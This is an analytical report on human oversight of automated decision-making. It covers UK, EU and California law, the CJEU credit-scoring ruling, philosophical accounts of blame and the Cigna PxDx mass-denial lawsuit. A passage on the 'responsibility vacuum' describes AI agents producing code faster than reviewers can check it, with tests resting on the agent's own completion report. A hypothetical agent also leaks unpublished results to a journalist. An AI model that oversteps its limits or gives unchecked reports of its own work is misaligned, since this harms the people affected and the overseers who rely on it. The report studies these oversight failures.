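Britain's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Organisations can now let software make many significant decisions alone if they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health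 records.

This limits human review to contested decisions. Reviewing 100,000 decisions at five minutes each takes about 8,300 hours, but if 5% of people ask for a review, reviewing only their cases takes about 420 hours. Reviewers could use the saved time to examine those cases properly. However, wrong decisions would stand for people who do not challenge them.

Organisations may not know whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, it found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

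California's rules, which the state's privacy regulator adopted in 2025, describe the reviewer's task in more detail. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. As adopted, they require businesses already using this technology to comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A doctor with ten seconds for each file might meet the first and last conditions but could hardly do the analysis, so the rules implicitly require some time for review.

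| Law | Authority | Competence | Time | Proven success at detecting faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, with training | Not mentioned; "support" might include it | Not expressly, but people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in guidelines | Only in guidelines | Not mentioned | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified; involvement must be "meaningful" | Not specified | Not mentioned | No |
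| California's rules | Yes | Yes, in interpreting and using the output | Only as needed to analyse the relevant information | No |

### Is an algorithm an explanation?

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the organisation reached it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the refusal was puzzling, since her credit score was good.

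According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the administrative court in Vienna had taken the view that the woman whose credit was assessed should receive, among other things, the formula behind the assessment. The CJEU disagreed. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

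In this report's terms, the Court recognised that giving a customer a long formula does not make it surveyable for her. It suggested that the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles Stewart's proposal to let people test a system with different inputs, except that the company would choose which changes to report, and could leave out some that a customer running the test herself might try.

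The algorithm still matters for checking whether the explanation is true, because the customer cannot tell from the explanation alone. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. Under the Court's ruling, the customer receives a short explanation and an official may receive the material behind it, but that official may lack the time or skill to compare the two.

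### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they legitimise flawed systems without correcting them, because the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the reviewer, adopt software that would otherwise seem too dangerous, and draw attention away from the officials who chose it and the company that built it. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, cites human involvement as a key safeguard in its automated detection of benefit fraud.

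The first step is too strong if it means that reviewers achieve nothing, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. But the second step only requires that people get less protection than they expect. If the public believes that reviewers stop nearly all wrongful decisions when they stop only 40%, the reviewers do some good, but the agency still receives more trust than it deserves.

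Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The proposal would then need democratic review and approval, as *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises.

Defenders of oversight laws can reply that a mandate creates duties to staff, train and test reviewers. If a law only required a person to approve each decision, an agency could comply by hiring someone to approve them without checking. Article 26 lets a regulator ask what training and support reviewers receive and whether they can overrule the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effectively" would also let the regulator ask whether the reviewers succeed. A company that fails in these duties risks a substantial fine.

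This reply answers Green only if regulators ask those questions. Evidence from British employers supports both sides. A regulator examined more than the formal arrangements and found that many reviewers were probably not meaningfully involved, but it did so almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply.

The AI Act also contains an exemption that seems to confirm Green's fear. A provider can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". No authority checks the provider's decision beforehand. The promise of a human reviewer can thus help exempt a system from the rules meant to ensure that human review works. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that providers should have to check their safeguards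 against automation bias before claiming the exemption. While the law was in preparation, the European Parliament warned that keeping a person "in the loop" is not feasible in every case, but the warning does not appear in the Act's final recitals.

### Measuring whether oversight works

No regulator has yet settled on a test for human oversight. The 2026 amendments require the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying several parts of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, and Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline*. In Britain, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to test their systems regularly and review them for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Such reviews can show whether the whole process treats groups differently, but to learn whether the human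 reviewers help, an employer would have to compare the software's recommendations with the final decisions.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) warns that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer understands a system's limitations well enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways a person can reduce harm: taking over when the machine fails, detecting and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that together they do better than either alone.

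This measure should count the errors a reviewer introduces as well as those she corrects, and account for how severe they are. Suppose software recommends refusing 10,000 claims and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong refusals but also overturns 80 of the 9,900 right ones, which is fewer than 1%. That leaves 120 wrong decisions, compared with 100 from the software alone. But if each wrongful refusal costs a claimant $5,000 and each wrongful payment costs the office $100, she prevents $300,000 of harm and causes $8,000.

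Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs, another might study results across many cases and have the system retrained, and a third might enforce legal obligations. They list the time available to reviewers among the conditions for effective oversight, and offer a template for organisations to document who does what. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

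Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to bear the cost. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest that the standards under the AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. A checklist could confirm that an office limits its reviewers' workload, but not that the reviewers catch faults.

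Testing reviewers with planted faults would give more direct evidence, but a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 67% to 89%. The result also applies only to similar faults reviewed under similar working conditions.

It is even harder to prove afterwards that automation bias caused a particular mistake. A wrong approval could have many causes, so Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the information reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

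For some decisions, people also disagree about what counts as a fault. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Markus Langer and colleagues, in which a hiring system's provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, although inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The reviewer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard. An examiner scoring the reviewer would first have to decide which standard was right.

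## Who is responsible for what nobody could have examined?

When a doctor who had ten seconds to look at a wrongful denial lets it through, the patient may want someone to blame, someone to explain what happened or someone to pay her bill. These need not be the same person. Someone is to blame for a harm if she did wrong and deserves resentment or punishment for it. She is answerable if others can fairly demand that she explain and justify her part. She is liable if she has to compensate the victim. A mother whose child breaks a neighbour's window may owe the neighbour an explanation and the cost of a new window, even if she watched the child with ordinary care and nobody blames her.

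Limits on inspection matter most for blame, because blame depends on what a person knew and what she could have done.

### When does ignorance excuse?

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller 2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The entry gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill and makes Mary fall. On an initial account of the knowledge condition, John is to blame only if he was aware of what pressing the button would do and of its moral significance, or if his ignorance was his own fault. Many philosophers think this account demands too much awareness.

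In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn imagine someone who puts arsenic in a cup of tea because she does not know that it is in the sugar. She should be excused, and few people dispute that ignorance excuses those who are not to blame for it.

Whether an inspector was ignorant depends on how one describes what she did. A doctor who signs 3,000 denials in a day does not know that a particular denial is wrongful, but she knows that she is denying claims without reading the files. Her ignorance may excuse her for rejecting that patient's valid claim, but not for failing to read the files.

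The principle that "ought implies can", often credited to Immanuel Kant, holds that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. Nobody can read 3,000 files in a day, so no doctor has a duty to. But a doctor can refuse to sign and can tell her employer that she has not reviewed the files, so she may still have a duty not to put her name to reviews that never took place.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

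A driver who falls asleep and hits a cyclist has no control over the car at that moment, but people still blame him if he set out knowing he was exhausted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility. The person fails to meet a condition of responsibility at the time of the act but met it at some suitable earlier time, and philosophers "trace" the responsibility back to that time. (This is different from the tracing condition for human control described earlier.) Likewise, a reviewer who agrees to handle 400 files a day, knowing she can properly read only 96, may be to blame for mistakes that she could no longer prevent by the afternoon.

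The philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that tracing often fails because the person did not know enough at the earlier time either. Perhaps the reviewer took the job when it involved 50 files a day and had no reason to expect 400. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that this problem is much less serious once the knowledge condition is examined closely. The problem is also less serious for the reviewer than for someone who makes a single decision, because she takes on the workload again every morning, and after a week of 400 files a day she knows what she is agreeing to.

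Philosophers also disagree about when ignorance is a person's own fault. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. Volitionists blame people for their ignorance only if they were aware that they should have informed themselves better. Attributionists blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Consider a manager who never asks how long his doctors spend on each claim. Volitionists excuse him if it never occurred to him that he should ask, but attributionists still blame him if he did not ask because he did not care what happened to patients. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, rejects the volitionist view because its idea of control is too narrow, and bases control on a person's capacities instead. On that approach, the manager may be to blame if he could and should have noticed the problem.

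### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that this no longer works for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and therefore cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

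His conclusion seems too strong. A company may know from tests that about 1% of its system's decisions will be wrong, even if it can't predict which ones. If it uses the system anyway, it has knowingly accepted that risk. His argument works better for kinds of harm that nobody anticipated.

Matthias's argument also does not fit a fixed list such as Cigna's PXDX. Anyone with the list can predict which claims it will flag, and Cigna did predict how many extra denials the nerve test would bring. The doctors' problem was the number of claims, not the machine's unpredictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* puts the argument more broadly: the less people can directly control a complex technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. That version might excuse a doctor with 3,000 claims a day, but not the people who decided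 how many claims she received.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, warned of the opposite mistake in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission called their actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their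 training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

Cigna's denial letters carry the name of a medical director, so a patient looking for someone to blame will find that doctor and not the people who wrote the list. Whether the doctor is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much she could have done differently.

### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, examine what happens when AI agents write code faster than people can review it. They define two things that a decision-maker needs. A person has authority over a decision if her organisation recognises her as the one who makes it, whether or not she understands it. She has capacity if she can work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what it does and how it might fail. For a decision D and any person or body E:

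Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬[Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)]

In words, there is a responsibility vacuum if the decision occurred and nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Their argument that such vacuums are unavoidable at scale has four steps:

1. Let G be the rate at which decisions arrive for approval, and H the rate at which a person can properly verify them. Many agents can work at once, so G has no fixed limit. H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.
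2. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision that she approves, and she is responsible for it.
3. Once G exceeds τH, where τ is some threshold, she has less than the minimum time she needs for each decision. She then relies on substitutes for understanding, such as a message that the code passed its automatic tests.
4. When G is far greater than H, she still has the authority but no longer has the capacity, and nobody else has both.

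The comparison of G with H resembles the earlier model of volume and capacity, but it leads to a conclusion about responsibility. Romanchuk and Bondar add that an organisation's records don't show when review has become hasty, because a careful approval and a hasty one leave the same entry. After an accident, the reviewer points to the tests, and the tests rest on the agent's own report that it had finished, so investigators never find anyone who both approved the change and understood it.

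The weakest part of the argument is the threshold, τ. Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure it, and say they need only show that it exists. Their examples are schematic, and they measured no real reviewers. Some rate of decisions would overwhelm any reviewer, but this does not establish that a particular company has reached that rate, or will. If τ were 1.1, a small rise in output would be enough to reach it, but if it were 20, many organisations might never do so.

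They also assert, but do not show, that review collapses suddenly at the threshold in a "phase transition". The best evidence described earlier suggests a gradual decline. Patent examiners who lost about half their time granted more applications, but not all of them.

Part of the suddenness comes from the definition. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to understand a decision, so she can verify 96 in an eight-hour day, and 120 arrive. If she gives each four minutes, she understands none well enough, and there are 120 vacuums. If she spends five minutes on each of 96 and approves the rest without checking them, there are 24. G and H are the same in both cases, so their ratio cannot determine how many decisions fall into a vacuum. Since she could have spent five minutes on any one of the 120, it is also not obvious that she lacked the capacity for that one. The definition needs to specify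 how she divides her time.

Romanchuk and Bondar's assumptions also leave out the people most likely to be responsible. They assume that authority applies to individual decisions, that nobody owns a batch of decisions as a whole, and that the organisation puts output ahead of careful checking. Somebody usually chose those arrangements. A manager who gives one reviewer the output of 50 agents may not understand any particular change to the code, but she has the authority to set the workload and can easily understand that it is too large. She can be to blame for the workload even if there is a vacuum over who understood each change.

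Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding more automatic tests makes the vacuum worse, because reviewers with limited time turn to the signals that take the least effort to check, and so pay less attention to the code. This is plausible, given how many programmers in the earlier experiment missed defects in code that had passed its check. But a test that stops bad changes before they reach the reviewer also reduces G. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data on which effect is larger.

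These objections matter little in extreme cases. If a doctor receives 3,000 claims a day but could read the files for only 96, G is about 31 times H, and no plausible value of τ would make the workload manageable.

### The mass denials at Cigna

ProPublica's figures imply that doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials. Three doctors accounted for roughly 264,000 of them. At the average pace, the doctor with 121,000 would have spent about 40 hours on them in two months, or an hour a day. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the doctors clicked and submitted, and that 50 claims took ten seconds. Every month, the medical directors received a scorecard counting the cases each had cleared.

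Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023. Three days later, Cigna (2023) issued a press release about "recent media misrepresentations" that described PxDx (Cigna's spelling) as a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a fuller statement, Cigna says the process covers about 50 inexpensive tests and procedures and applies only after the patient has received treatment. According to Cigna, the software matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. Cigna also says that the software approves 94% of the claims automatically, that medical directors review those that do not match, and that a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code. It adds that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

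The 94% does not show whether the other 6% of decisions were right. Neither does a figure Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers raised in a letter to the company. According to ProPublica, about 80% of a certain group of refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned, but these were not PxDx denials.

Cigna also disputes the reported times. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph that contains the 1.2-second figure, and denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarises its case, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate. It says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. This list does not include the patient's medical record. The two sides disagree about how long the doctors took and what they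 had to examine. Deciding whether a patient needed a test could take much longer than checking that two codes do not match, which might take a few seconds.

The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in March 2025, let part of the lawsuit continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system and signed the denials. The judge held that the plans' wording does not allow software to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that lets only a competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, if their account was true,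 a doctor could not even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds. Judges accept a plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, so he did not find that the doctors had worked at that speed.

The judge ruled in the same order that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna presented evidence that it had not used the process on their claims and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

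A fourth patient left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), so two named plaintiffs remain. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. At a page a minute, reading them would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, and the two sides have agreed to use software in the search. Hoff reported that the patients have asked to represent 3 million people. Under the timetable the two sides proposed in August, Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to oppose that request, and the patients would have until 15 March to reply. A trial would start no earlier than November 2027. Patients in Connecticut are bringing a similar case.

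### Who could have done otherwise?

If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors could not have read every file, but they could have read a random sample. A doctor who opened five randomly chosen files a day would have spent about 25 minutes a day on them and read 200 in forty working days. If all 200 denials had been justified, she could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the denials she signed were wrongful. If several had been wrongful, she would have had a reason to stop signing.

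Refusing to sign could have got a doctor into trouble at work. Debby Day, who reviewed claims at Cigna for 15 years, says her bosses pressed her to work faster. A ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna expected decisions on advance authorisation to take four minutes, and that colleagues told Day they could not do a good job in that time. Newser reports that Cigna put Day on a performance improvement programme and that she retired in 2022. The company calls her a "disgruntled" former employee and denies that its policies encourage denials. Day's account mainly concerns other kinds of review, but a PxDx doctor might reasonably have expected similar pressure. The doctor might also have thought that a colleague would sign whatever she refused. These are reasons to blame the doctor less, but they do not make what she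 signed true.

Cigna's managers could see from the scorecards, without understanding any patient's condition, that no doctor could read so many files. They could have hired more doctors, shortened the list or had someone read a sample of the files.

The simplest alternative for the executives who approved the list was to pay the claims. Before Cigna added the nerve test to the list in 2014, it paid every claim for that test without review. An internal presentation estimated that the change would save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 for each extra denial, and acknowledged that it would create "a negative customer experience". The shortage of doctors became a problem only because Cigna chose to deny these claims on medical grounds, which required a doctor.

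A former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. If so, those who asked the lawyers have a partial excuse for believing the process was legal. But asking suggests they had noticed how little review the process involved, so even a volitionist could hold them responsible for not finding out how often the denials were wrong.

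People outside the company also had some power to investigate. Employers who benefited from the savings could have asked Cigna for an error rate, and regulators could have asked insurers how long their doctors spent on each denial. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the process, as a reporter described it, raised "some red flags". But outsiders knew less than Cigna's managers, and it is hard to blame them for failing to investigate something they had not heard of.

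Blame seems to increase with control over the workload, at least on the reported facts. If the court accepts Cigna's account that doctors looked at everything a simple coding decision required, the main question will be whether the company promised its members more than that.

### Moving responsibility to where someone can carry it

Romanchuk and Bondar think that better tools and training cannot fill the vacuum, and they offer organisations three choices: limit the number of decisions, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or openly let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. To compare these and other proposals, suppose that an insurer denies 100,000 claims a year and that 1,000 of the denials are wrongful, each costing a patient $350.

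Under the batch proposal, a senior doctor answers for all 100,000 denials together. She cannot know about each one, but by reading a random sample of 1,000 files, which takes 83 hours, she would probably find about ten wrongful denials and learn that the overall rate is near 1%. She can fulfil a duty to keep that rate low, so the duty is consistent with "ought implies can". However, she needs the power to stop or slow the denials, because without it she too would be in a moral crumple zone. Patients whose claims she did not sample would still need a way to appeal.

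A second proposal puts a duty on whoever sets the number of decisions to be reviewed. A manager would have to either assign no more decisions than the reviewers have time to examine or stop claiming that a doctor reviews each one. A regulator could enforce this without opening any files. At five minutes each, 100,000 denials would keep nearly five doctors busy full-time, so an insurer with one doctor would be in breach, however accurate its list was. The rule could not make doctors pay attention, though, and it would depend on who sets the minimum time. If the insurer can declare that ten seconds is enough, one doctor could do the whole job in about seven weeks.

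Strict liability makes an organisation compensate victims even if it took every reasonable precaution. It avoids the knowledge condition because nobody has to prove what anyone knew. In the example, the insurer would owe $350,000 if every wrongful denial came to light, but only $17,500 if 5% of those patients appealed. To make it bear the full cost, a court would have to charge it $7,000 for each denial that a patient successfully challenged. Existing strict liability laws may not cover such cases. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products covers software, but it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a bill an insurer refused to pay.

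Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose what they call strict moral answerability. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved each reply, but she might overlook what matters to her if she looked only at overall patterns. They suggest that, before the agent starts, she set out rules, values and conditions under which it should consult her. She would then inspect what it did and revise them. If the agent still sent a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist, she would have to answer for it whether or not she was at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier.

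This gives the colleague an account from someone who chose how the agent would operate, which compensation does not. It also distinguishes between ways the arrangement might have failed. The research leader may have forgotten to write a rule about unpublished work, the agent may have misinterpreted or broken the rule, or she may have missed earlier signs of trouble when she inspected its messages. But answerability has little effect if any explanation will do. An insurer, for example, could reply only that it followed its usual process. The explanation has to be given to a forum in Bovens's sense, which can ask further questions and impose consequences.

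Answerability without fault also depends on luck. Two people might write the same rules for the same agent, and only one might have to explain a disaster. Punishing her would be unfair, but requiring her only to explain herself is easier to accept, since the person whose secrets the agent revealed was also unlucky.

The volume duty probably prevents the most harm, because it applies before anyone makes a mistake and regulators can check it with little effort. Strict liability does more for a victim who has already come forward. An organisation could be subject to both.

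### Does limited capacity excuse whoever chose the workload?

A critic may object that if reviewers can't be blamed for missing what they had no time to read, a company could protect itself by overloading them. A doctor reviewing claims would say she had no time, and the executive would say the reviews were her responsibility.

The doctor is excused for missing a fault because she could not have examined every file. That does not excuse the executive's separate decision about her workload. He could have changed how many files she received, and he could have worked out that the workload was impossible by multiplying the number of files by the time each takes to examine. If he gave her that workload in order to have an excuse, he is more to blame than if he had been careless.

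Vargas's problem hardly applies here, because a workload is seldom the result of one decision in the distant past. Cigna has used PxDx for more than a decade and, according to ProPublica, counted its doctors' cases every month. An executive who did not foresee the volume at the start could have learned of it from the next scorecard. A volitionist might still excuse an executive who never looked at the scorecards and never suspected that he should. This is a good reason for a law requiring managers to record and sign off the time available for each decision, because they could not then say that the question had never occurred to them.

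The harm can still be out of proportion to the blame. The person who wrote the list may have expected doctors to check its results, the lawyers may have assumed the list was medically sound, and the doctors may have trusted both. Each would then have made a small, partly excusable mistake, yet thousands of patients could receive bills they did not owe. A workload can also grow without anyone choosing it, as when applicants using AI suddenly send a patent office far more applications. For the first few weeks, perhaps nobody there is to blame for the hasty reviews. Once managers have seen the figures, they are choosing between a queue, more staff and worse decisions, and they are responsible for that choice.
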